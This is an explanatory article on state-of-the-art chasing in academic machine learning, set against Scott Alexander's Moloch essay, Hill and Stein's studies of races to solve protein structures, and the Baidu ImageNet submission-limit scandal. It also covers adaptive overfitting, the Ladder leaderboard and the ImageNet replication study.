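# State-of-the-art chasing in academic machine learning as a race for prestige

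## State-of-the-art chasing and the claim that it is a race for prestige

State-of-the-art chasing, or SOTA-chasing, is research that aims to beat the best published score on a shared test and leaves little else for others to use. Machine learning researchers mostly use the term to complain about their own field. In a wider dispute about why people race, several writers hold that racing, with the corner-cutting and overstatement that come with it, grows out of competition for status and can happen without a profit motive. Academic machine learning is a natural place to check this, since university researchers, at first sight, gain mostly reputation from topping a leaderboard.

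### Benchmarks and records

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on 60,000 of the images and use the other 10,000, the test set, only to count how many digits the program reads correctly. The images and the counting rule are an example of a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their score, and the state of the art (SOTA) is the best score published so far. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the recipe in a few steps: split the data, let people do anything they like with the training part, rank the results on the test part, and let the model builders compete.

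According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best methods now read about 99.87 percent of the MNIST test digits correctly, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. That is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 images. A method that made 12 would be the new state of the art, though researchers would learn little about handwriting recognition from it.

The computational linguists Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni defined SOTA-chasing in 2022 as papers that "report SOTA numbers, but contribute little of lasting value to the literature". This definition excludes papers that set a record with a good new idea. It can take years to tell the two kinds apart, so nobody can count SOTA-chasing directly. Oh (2026), in *Position*, instead searched the abstracts of papers accepted at the major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share mentioning "state-of-the-art" often exceeded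 30 percent. That share includes excellent papers as well as pointless ones, so it measures how much the field cares about records but doesn't show how many of those records matter.

### Why conference papers count for so much

In most sciences a career rests on journal articles, but in computer science conferences are often more prestigious. *Beyond Journals* (2026) describes Hungarian researchers who rework papers already accepted by a leading conference into journal versions purely so that their national evaluation system will recognize them. According to *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), committees use acceptance at a top conference as a signal in decisions about hiring, tenure, awards and funding. About 15 percent of submissions get in, and reviewers reject about another 40 percent that are sound. Luck evens out for a senior professor with many submissions, but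 not for a doctoral student with two or three.

Researchers publish more when employers hire by counting papers. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes this cycle in the neighboring field of software engineering. Publication counts help decide who gets hired, so people submit and resubmit more, conferences become more selective, and each acceptance becomes worth more as a result. The same cycle is visible in AI. *Position* (2025), a critique of the AI conference system, projects that each faculty member will publish more than six papers a year by 2030 if the current exponential growth continues.

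A record score helps a paper get through conference review because it is easy to judge. Church and Kordoni argue that conferences now assign papers to reviewers largely by software, and that many reviewers do not know the topic. Authors therefore need an argument that can persuade reviewers who may not know the topic, such as a higher score. Church and Kordoni repeat a complaint about a reviewer for a 2019 language-processing conference who wrote three lines and named the paper's failure to beat the state of the art as its main weakness. They attribute state-of-the-art chasing to poor reviewing and a lack of leadership in the field, and decline to blame authors or reviewers for responding to the system as they find it.

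Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight junior computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Eight people are too few to establish a difference between fields, but the contrast counts somewhat against the view that academic ambition alone produces state-of-the-art chasing, because people in the other subfields also want jobs and tenure.

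### The claim that status is enough

The best-known general version of the claim is "Meditations on Moloch", an essay published in July 2014 by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It describes situations in which each competitor must give up something of value to keep up, and all end worse off. Alexander called these multipolar traps and named them Moloch, after a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The entry on *Moloch* at the forum LessWrong gives an example from academic life. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do, but the total grant money stays the same. Anyone who stops alone loses their place to a keener applicant.

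Many readers of the poem take Moloch to stand for capitalism. Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of it, but not the whole. It is one of the fourteen traps he lists, which also include arms races, cancer cells and science. He argues that a scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own will get fewer striking results than her colleagues, and a journal that prints negative findings on its own will look duller than its competitors. Both would make these changes if everyone else did so first.

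Alexander's essay gives only limited support to the idea of an academic race to the bottom. He puts science in a milder group of traps, along with education and government corruption, where some outside force (usually social stigma) keeps competition in check. In those cases, he writes, there is no actual race to the bottom, and the system keeps working fairly well but wastes resources that nobody can save.

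Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered a week later in *Moloch* (Armstrong, 2014). Its section "Academic Moloch" proposes studying Alexander's idea academically and does not claim that academia is a trap. Armstrong gives a reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything it does not reward. He argues that the outcome depends on whether a competitor can win by excelling on one measure or needs a minimum on several. A politician would drop substance if appearance alone could win, but not if winning required some of each. Applied to conferences, the question is whether a high score can get a careless paper accepted or whether reviewers also insist on a fair comparison. Armstrong adds that information helps, since coffee growers who use a pesticide that sickens their customers will suffer once the customers find out.

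Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI researchers. In a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he treated the time left before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as a common resource. He said researchers use it up by publishing to earn "status and higher salaries". They can keep a result internal, demonstrate it publicly, publish a paper, release the code or release the trained model. In his account, each further step brings the researcher more prestige and gives a little more help to everyone else trying to build AGI. He proposed that labs let people keep discoveries unpublished and still be promoted.

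Yudkowsky mentions money together with status, and the employers he has in mind are mostly companies, above all DeepMind, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Facebook's AI research group. Salaries and promotions there come out of corporate budgets. Elsewhere in the chat he guesses that many people would build an unsafe AGI because they expect it to be "super neat" or "super profitable". All this fits the view that vanity adds to commercial pressure, but it is poor evidence that vanity would be enough on its own.

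Others think this picture is too dark. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* contends that Alexander seems to assume perfectly selfish competitors, and that making them 95 percent selfish is enough to change the outcome. One reader of the essay on LessWrong pointed out that scientists can praise colleagues who hold to stricter standards than the average and criticize lax ones, which will raise the standard without everyone agreeing to switch at once. Factory owners cannot do this because their money comes from customers, whereas scientists get status from one another. A race for prestige ought therefore to be easier to stop than a race for sales, and if scientists still fail to stop it, that failure needs explaining.

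### The rival explanation

One reply is that universities are part of the market too. They compete for students, staff and grants, companies fund part of their research and hire their graduates, and a student who tops a leaderboard may be applying for a job in industry. On this view, commercial pressure reaches universities in the form of prestige. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, point out that commercial publishers' profit margins have in some years come close to those of Google and Apple, though the paper is about journals, which matter less in computer science than elsewhere. A closer example, from *Beyond Journals*, is that several Chinese universities directly fund papers at top-ranked conferences. Benchmarks themselves began as a way to decide who should get funding. Church and Kordoni recall how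 Charles Wayne, a manager at American government agencies, used regular evaluations to keep public, non-commercial funding flowing into speech and language research for some three decades from the mid-1980s, after an earlier loss of confidence had cut it off.

### When a competition is a race

Much competition is harmless, so the word "race" needs a stricter meaning. A competition is a race when rewards depend on relative position, competitors sacrifice quality for speed, and anyone who slows down alone loses.

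Success depends most clearly on relative position at the top of a leaderboard, which has room for only one entry. It also depends on relative position in any priority race, where the first to publish gets most of the credit. Economists have modeled such races in detail. Conference acceptance depends less on relative position because organizers can accept more papers, and have done so on a large scale, so one author's success need not prevent another's. The jobs and awards that researchers compete for later are scarcer.

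Whether people sacrifice quality for speed is an empirical question. Oh compared pairs of top models on each of ten public leaderboards, checking whether the model with the better average led by a meaningful margin, won most of the individual tasks, and would still lead if a few datasets were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these tests. The failure rate ranged from about 39 percent on a benchmark of school and professional exam questions to about 75 percent on a benchmark for time series forecasting. On the exam benchmark, the top two models were 0.08 percent apart.

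These are small margins for declaring a winner. But Oh compared leaderboard entries without checking the papers behind them, and companies built many of the language models in the sample, so the numbers are weak evidence about professors in particular. They also concern overclaiming, or stating more than the experiments support, which is a different fault from cutting corners. Oh stresses that describing the same results honestly would take no extra experiments. Exaggerating therefore saves an author no time and only makes the paper more persuasive.

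Oh argues that researchers who hedge their conclusions alone are at a disadvantage, that conferences do not penalize exaggeration, and that only rules set by the conferences can break the pattern. This is plausible, but Oh does not show that hedged papers fare worse with reviewers. Gelman (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, welcomed a simulation by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath that reproduces the growth of junk science, partly because he too sees incentives that push scientists towards chance findings and discourage them from admitting that published results may be spurious. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *No, it's not the incentives, it's you*, objects that scientists have talked themselves into learned helplessness. Many of them already preregister their analysis plans and try hard to refute their own hypotheses. A commenter replied that Yarkoni gave no evidence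 that other professions resist their incentives any better, which is fair but does not answer his main point. If careful scientists can get by, the incentives are less binding than they appear.

### What would settle it

The claim that researchers are "racing without profit" has a strong and a modest form. The strong form holds that status would be enough to drive the race even if winning brought no money. The modest form holds only that no company needs to be making a profit from the contest, so it allows for personal gains such as a professor's raise. Because prestige in a university nearly always brings some salary or grant money eventually, the strong form may be impossible to test cleanly, and most of the useful evidence will bear on the modest one.

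The best support would be a case in which no company stood to gain, rivalry varied, and quality fell where rivalry was fiercest. Bad work on its own proves little, because people without rivals are careless too. The claim would be weaker if the corner-cutting turned up mainly where there were cash bonuses or company teams, or if researchers who took their time lost nothing by it. Four questions bring this out for any particular case:

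1. What was the prize? A line on a leaderboard, a conference acceptance and a job offer are different rewards, and one can stand in for another.

2. Which corners did people cut, and how did anyone measure it? An audit that reruns the experiments is worth more than the impression that standards have slipped.

3. Was money really absent? Bonuses, grants and company employers all count, and so does the prospect of a job in industry.

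4. Who could change the rules? Participants in TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of text search, sign a form that forbids explicit advertising of their results; Church and Kordoni report that the temptation to boast persists, but the organizers could at least impose the rule. At a machine learning conference the equivalent power lies with the program chairs, the researchers who run the selection of papers and set its rules. Companies that compete for customers have no program chairs.

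## Structural biology: what a race for credit does to quality

Structural biologists compete hard to be the first to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their field has little to do with machine learning, but it probably has the best measurements of a race for credit in any science. A central archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds almost every published structure, with quality scores and the dates when each team reached certain stages. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test whether rivalry makes scientists rush and whether the work suffers.

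### Why a careful scientist would rush

In their model, two scientists work on the same problem, and neither knows how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to spend on getting the project started, which in this field mostly means trying to grow a crystal of the protein. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing. Extra time improves the result, though by less and less, but also gives the rival more chance to publish first. The first to publish gets more credit, but the second gets some.

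Projects also differ in potential, meaning the acclaim that a good solution would bring. Both scientists invest more in starting a promising project, so each is more likely to face a competitor and publishes sooner. Potential speeds up work only by increasing competition, because it raises the reward for fast and slow work in the same proportion. If this is right, scientists hurry most when they work on the most important problems.

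The following example is a simplified illustration, not Hill and Stein's own formula. Suppose that quality after time m is 1−e^(−m), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The scientist discounts later rewards at rate r, a rival may finish first at rate h, and the winner takes all. With k = r + h, the expected reward for publishing at time m is

e^(−km) × (1 − e^(−m)).

This is largest when m = ln(1+1/k), which gives a quality of 1/(1+k). With r = 0.25 and no rival, the scientist works for 1.61 units of time and reaches a quality of 0.80. With a rival at h = 0.75, she stops after 0.69 units, with a quality of 0.50.

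If she refuses to rush and holds out for 0.80, her chance of finishing first drops from 59 to 30 percent, and her expected reward drops from 0.25 to 0.16. She loses more than a third of that reward when she slows down alone, so this is a race in the strict sense.

### How Hill and Stein measured it

Most teams find a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography. They grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays through them, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern of spots. A hurried team can save time by settling for poorer crystals or by refining the model less, since refinement is tedious and ends when the scientist decides the fit is good enough.

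Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into one index. Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data. R-free measures how well the model fits roughly a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside beforehand, much like a test set in machine learning. The third measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles, usually a sign of a mistake. The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate them. The measures depend only on how well a team did the work, so a dull protein can score as high as a famous one. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that the scores are available even for projects that lost a race and never became a paper.

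To measure potential, the two economists predicted how highly each structure's paper would rank for citations in its first three years. They used only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in the actual rankings. A project counted as part of a race if the losing team had already submitted its structure to the archive when the winner's became public. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure. This leaves out growing the crystals, often the slowest step, so they are more cautious about their results on speed.

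The main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, in ordinary laboratories only. The more promising proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished their structures two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

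A gap of that size matters to researchers who design drugs around a protein's shape. They need a fairly sharp structure, and about 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss the usual resolution threshold.

Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably isn't just due to important proteins being harder to solve. It also isn't just due to careless scientists picking fashionable topics, because the same laboratory head tends to do worse work on more promising projects. However, the difference in speed between projects by the same laboratory head is too uncertain to count as evidence.

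### Scientists with less to gain from being first

A more persuasive test uses structural genomics groups, which solve protein structures with public money. They aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible so that later structures are easier to solve. In the sample, they published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If promising proteins had lower-quality structures only because they were harder to solve, quality should fall with potential as steeply in these groups as in other laboratories.

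Quality falls less steeply with a protein's potential in structural genomics groups than in other laboratories, though the two do about equally well on unpromising proteins. From this comparison, Hill and Stein attribute a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months of working time to competition. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, whereas the other laboratories spent less time on them.

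Quality still falls with potential in the structural genomics groups. Either they feel some rivalry too, or important proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate for this reason. They also did not remove the difference in team size. The structural genomics groups list about eight people per structure, against fewer than five elsewhere, and a larger team might cope better with a hard protein whether or not it has rivals. Speed by itself is not a sign of poor work, since these groups submit their structures more than a year sooner on average, probably because they rarely write a paper first.

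Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that avoids these problems, but it relies on what people say they would do. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some, at random, that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing. Those respondents expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they had no rival expected to take 17. Rivalry lowered an index of the checks they would carry out before submitting, such as repeating key experiments, by only 3.4 percent, though people may be reluctant to admit to skipping checks. In a wider version with 8,237 researchers in ten fields, which did not include computer science, rivalry shortened the expected time in every field.

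### What the rushing cost

Other scientists often solve the structures of important proteins again. When Hill and Stein replaced each rushed structure with the best later version, about 75 percent of the quality gap disappeared. But improving a structure is slow and expensive because it nearly always means starting again with a new crystal. The first improvement took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

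They estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on these repairs since the archive opened in 1971. They multiplied the number of repeated structures, about 19,000 to 55,000 depending on the definition, by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each. At their preferred cost of $120,000, the total is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

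The lower end is easier to defend. The highest figure counts every repeated structure, including those that brought no improvement, and a team may have other reasons to return to a protein, such as studying it bound to a different molecule. Later teams can also save money by building on the first structure. The estimate leaves out the harm from waiting, which would raise it, and the benefits of competition, which would lower it. Competition may draw more effort into important problems and bring results out earlier, and Hill and Stein do not recommend less of it overall.

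### What second place costs

A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured how much scientists lose when a rival publishes first. It identified 1,611 races in which both teams had finished their structures before either became public, so the loser could not have copied the winner. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University were racing to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months earlier, but Irvine submitted its structure a week sooner, and that structure became public two months sooner. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and had 52 citations after five years, while Leiden's appeared in a specialist journal and had 39.

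On average, the losing paper gets 21 percent fewer citations and is nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. That is a real penalty but far from winner-takes-all, since the loser still gets 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Scientists who lose a race also get 20 percent fewer citations on their later papers, and novices who lose get 34 percent fewer.

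In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents expected a citation penalty of 59 percent for being beaten to publication, almost three times the real one. They put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent in the data. This matters for the model because a scientist's decision to rush depends on the penalty she expects. The table extends the earlier illustration by giving the runner-up a share of the winner's reward, with the same rival (h = 0.75) and discounting (r = 0.25).

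| Illustration | Runner-up's reward, as a share of the winner's | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | (none) | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Penalty as measured | 79% | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| Penalty as scientists expect it | 41% | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Winner takes all | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With these made-up rates, the actual penalty for being beaten to publication would hardly lower quality, and most of the damage would come from exaggerated fear of it. If that is roughly true of real laboratories, telling scientists the actual odds would be a simple remedy. Some journals have gone further and promised not to penalize a paper because a rival published first.

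Structural biologists traditionally left a protein alone once another team had announced crystals of it. In Hill and Stein's model this is close to ideal, because a second team adds nothing once the first has a crystal, and the first can then take its time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures ran short. So scientists can restrain a race for prestige through custom, as critics of Alexander's gloomier picture expected, but a similar custom may be hard to keep in machine learning, which has also grown a great deal.

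Commercial profit plays a small part in this race. According to Hill and Stein, patents on protein structures were rare even before a 2013 US Supreme Court ruling excluded naturally occurring proteins, and only 15 percent of the scientists in their sample work for companies or nonprofit laboratories. The field is therefore close to a test case for the claim about racing without profit, and its results are good evidence for the modest form of that claim. They do not establish the strong form, and some proteins attract many researchers partly because they matter for drugs.

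### Bad methods without bad scientists

Hill and Stein's scientists choose to rush. In the simulation that Gelman welcomed, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed that methods can get worse even if nobody chooses to. They simulated 100 honest laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a habitual level of effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals accept every positive new result and no negative ones. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a replacement that inherits its habits with small random changes. Real students also learn their methods from the laboratories that train them, and productive laboratories place more students.

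In the model, a careful laboratory has its effort set at 75 on a scale from 1 to 100, and a careless one at 15. Both detect 80 percent of true hypotheses. The careful laboratory starts a study in 62.5 percent of rounds and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false hypotheses it tests. The careless one starts a study in 76.5 percent of rounds and wrongly confirms 20 percent. These rates imply that, when all studies test new ideas, the careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers, and about 69 percent of its papers are false, compared with 36 percent of the careful laboratory's. If hiring committees count papers, they will favor researchers from the careless laboratory, who will teach its methods to the next generation.

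In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication, meaning repeating other people's studies, slowed the decline in effort but did not prevent it. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the original paper. Even with that penalty, and with half of all studies being replications, effort still fell to its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and ended up with the best records of all.

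Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction to *The natural selection of bad science*, reporting a coding error in the runs where laboratories could evolve how often they replicated. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* and found a brief burst of replication that the error had hidden, but the original conclusions held.

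The simulation partly answers Yarkoni, who told scientists to stop blaming incentives. A scientist in the model can behave well, but she trains fewer successors than her careless colleagues, so her methods become rarer. The model's weak point is its assumption that careers depend only on the number of papers. Smaldino and McElreath concede that real careers also depend on the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues, which can hold standards up. Their historical evidence is consistent with this. They collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, and found that a typical study had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small real effect. That chance did not fall over the five decades, whereas methods in the simulation get worse over time.

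*More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, argues that people can add papers to their CVs without necessarily lowering the quality of their work. One way to do this, as Smaldino and McElreath also note, is to contribute a little to many joint projects.

### What carries over to machine learning

Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to apply in another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising, coming second must hurt, and quality must depend more on steady work than on sudden breakthroughs. Machine learning seems to meet the first easily, since a popular leaderboard gives everyone the same target. It meets the second where reviewers ask for a record, because a score that would have won last month may no longer impress them. It meets the third in part. A good idea may come suddenly, but tuning older methods fairly and repeating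 each experiment take steady work, and a team in a hurry can skip both without changing its headline number.

Computing researchers also fear being scooped. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study, participants described posting papers online before peer review to put a time stamp on an idea. One said that if you wait for review, others "may scoop your idea". By contrast, 80 percent of the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. Early posting protects an author against losing a race during a slow review, which is how Leiden lost. It also lets researchers win the race before any reviewer has looked at the work, which could make rushing worse. Neither study measures which effect is larger.

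Quality is much harder to measure in machine learning than in structural biology. The archive scores the quality of a protein structure separately from the protein's importance, and authors get most of their credit for solving the protein. In machine learning, the benchmark score is used to judge quality and also earns the credit. It does not show whether the authors tuned the rival method as carefully as their own, or reported the best of many runs. Each protein structure is also checked against its own set-aside data, whereas machine learning researchers may compete on one test set for years. Machine learning also has no obvious counterpart to the structural genomics groups, whose many researchers do the same work as their competitors with less interest in being first, so it is harder to separate the effects of rivalry from those of difficulty.

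The two fields may also differ in how they correct poor work. Biologists use the structure of an important protein for decades, so someone has a reason to solve it again properly. A benchmark record loses most of its interest once someone beats it. Rerunning a machine learning experiment is often cheaper than growing a new crystal, at least when the code is public, but fewer people have a reason to do it, so an unfair comparison can stand until somebody audits it.

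## ImageNet: a public leaderboard, a cheating case and a test of overfitting

The closest thing in machine learning to the protein race was a yearly image-recognition contest. From 2010 to 2017, a group of university researchers ran the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, using part of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs checked and sorted by paid online workers. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, and then had the programs categorize 100,000 new photographs (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

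Each photograph had only one correct label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry beside an apple might therefore be unfairly marked wrong. The organizers let programs give five answers per photograph and counted a mistake only if all five were wrong. The top-5 error is the share of photographs with such a mistake.

The organizers published the test photographs but kept the labels secret after the first year. Teams uploaded their answers to a server, which returned a score. The server stayed open between contests so that researchers could report results in papers, but each team could use it only twice a week. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had "never had a problem with researchers abusing the system".

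### Universities against companies

About 21 teams entered the ImageNet challenge in its first three years combined, followed by 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years up to 2014 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for later years.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with two American universities | 28.2% |
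| 2011 | Xerox's European research center | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Momenta, a Chinese company, with Oxford | 2.25% |

In 2012 three researchers from Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a large neural network, almost ten percentage points ahead of the next team. Most entrants in 2013 used the same kind of network, and by 2014 all the leading ones did. Companies won most years, but universities stayed close. Oxford came second in 2014 with an error rate of 7.3 percent. The two groups also overlapped. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler entered with a colleague at New York University and, separately, through his company Clarifai, which won.

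### The Baidu case

In early 2015 the leading programs passed a symbolic mark, the error rate measured for a human. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 percent on February 6 and Google 4.8 percent five days later. Russakovsky and colleagues had measured 5.1 percent for one person who had practiced on 500 photographs. A second person, with less practice, got 12 percent wrong.

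On May 11 a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported an error rate of 4.58 percent. The previous best was 4.82 percent, according to MIT Technology Review figures quoted in the forum post *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*. The difference was about 240 photographs in 100,000.

Three days later the contest's organizers noticed that one team had been evading the submission limit. Their first public notice, on the ImageNet website (2015), did not name the team, but a second statement on June 2 identified it as Baidu. Between November 28 and May 13, Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over that period.

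The organizers said this mattered because a team that tests many similar programs can report whichever happens to score best and can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop next. They told Baidu that its results were not comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay off the server and out of the contest for 12 months.

The team leader, Ren Wu, at first apologized for a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry, concluded that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Wu denied cheating. The rule on the server page read "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and Wu took "you" to mean each person. His paper had five authors, so by his count the team could have submitted about 260 times. He conceded that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week. The wording allows his reading, but that doesn't explain why five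 people needed 30 accounts, and the organizers had described the limit as applying to teams in their 2014 paper.

### What the team had to gain

Baidu's team stood to gain the record and the attention that came with it. The contest offered no prize that would justify the risk, and Baidu's score was not a contest entry, since the team got it from the year-round server and published it in a paper. A difference of 240 photographs in 100,000 would not have noticeably changed any product. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes benchmark competition as a sport whose participants strive for recognition under shared rules. Wu's defense fits that description. He told AIwire that his team had "obtained the world's best result", and complained that rival scientists were trying to discredit its approach, which relied on raw computing power.

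But recognition is also useful to companies. Inverse's *Chinese software giant Baidu cheats its way past Google on AI test* pointed out that such scores impress the researchers whom technology companies want to hire, and The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) noted that the challenge was commercially important to many firms. The case therefore supports the modest form of the claim about racing without profit, because nobody was making money from the contest itself. It is little evidence for the strong form, because Wu's salary came from a company that wanted to look good at AI.

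The case is also awkward evidence about academics, since the one known offender was a company team while many university teams competed on the same server. But this is a single case, and the organizers took more than five months to notice a team with 30 accounts, so they might well have missed one with two. An internal letter from Baidu (2015), signed by Andrew Ng and reposted on a forum, mentions rumors among the junior engineers that other organizations had several accounts. It also says the engineers tested repeatedly because they specialized in computer systems and did not understand why this was a problem.

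The organizers excluded Baidu eight days after noticing the violations. They could do so because they owned the test labels and the server, which every team needed to get a comparable score.

### How repeated testing passes luck off as progress

Every test score is partly luck, so researchers who test many versions of a program on the same data and keep whatever does well will keep lucky versions along with good ones. This is adaptive overfitting, in which the published score goes up but the program does no better on new data. Zeiler told the Wall Street Journal that the organizers limited access to the test set for this reason, according to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015).

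In an extreme case, a contestant who knows nothing submits 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sheets will score above 50 percent by luck. The contestant keeps only those and, for each question, gives the answer that most of them give. This combined sheet will score about 60 percent on the test but only about 50 percent on new questions.

Baidu could not have gained nearly as much, because its test set was a hundred times larger. At an error of about 4.7 percent, chance typically moves a score on 100,000 photographs by 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made unrelated mistakes, the one with the best score would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is three-quarters of Baidu's margin over Google. But slight variants of one program make mostly the same mistakes, so the real gain from picking the best score was probably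 smaller. It is unknown how much the team gained by using test scores to guide its research.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a fix while Baidu was still submitting. Their leaderboard reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, η. In symbols, if R is the best error reported so far and E is the error of the new submission, the leaderboard reports

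- E, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if E < R − η;
- R again, otherwise.

If η is 0.5 points and a contestant's previous best error is 15.0 percent, submitting a program with an error of 14.7 percent leaves the displayed score at 15.0, while a program with an error of 14.3 percent changes it to 14.5. The contestant in the random-answers example would see the score hardly change after the first few sheets, and so could not tell which ones to keep.

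In theory, the Ladder is much more accurate than an ordinary leaderboard. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, Blum and Hardt show that the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard it can grow in proportion to √k. Doubling the submissions from 200 to 400 therefore raises the worst-case error by about 41 percent on an ordinary leaderboard and about 4 percent on the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt attacked both designs, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder developed only a small bias.

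The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each contestant has one account, an assumption Baidu broke. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy, so 30 accounts would need about 30 times as many photographs. Blum and Hardt also offer a stricter version that does not assume one account per contestant and compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever made them.

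### New photographs, old rankings

If adaptive overfitting were common, years of competition on ImageNet should have produced programs that did well only on ImageNet's own test photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period. Online workers selected the photographs using the original instructions. The researchers then ran dozens of published programs on the new set, and this time a program's first answer had to be right.

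Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and the Toronto network of 2012 from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. The top-5 error of the best program of 2018 rose by an amount equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking, however, barely changed. The Toronto network ranked 64th on both the old and the new photographs. It trailed the best program by 26.4 points on the old ones and 28.2 on the new ones. In general, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting should have narrowed the gaps instead, because later researchers had seen more test scores and had more opportunity to exploit them.

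Recht and colleagues think that their photographs were harder. When they kept only the photographs that workers had most often matched to the right category, the programs did 2 points better than on the original test. Small differences in how people choose photographs can therefore move scores more than one might expect after a decade of work on a benchmark, and claims that programs had overtaken humans by a fraction of a point look weak. Narrow leads did not hold up well either. The top program on the old test had led a close rival by 0.4 points, a wider margin than Baidu's, but it fell to third on the new test and the rival came first.

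Recht and colleagues replicated the set of 50,000 photographs whose labels were public, because most researchers developed their programs on those. No server limited how often researchers could test on them, so this was a harder test for the field than replicating the secret test set would have been. However, the experiment cannot rule out that overfitting inflated all scores by about the same amount.

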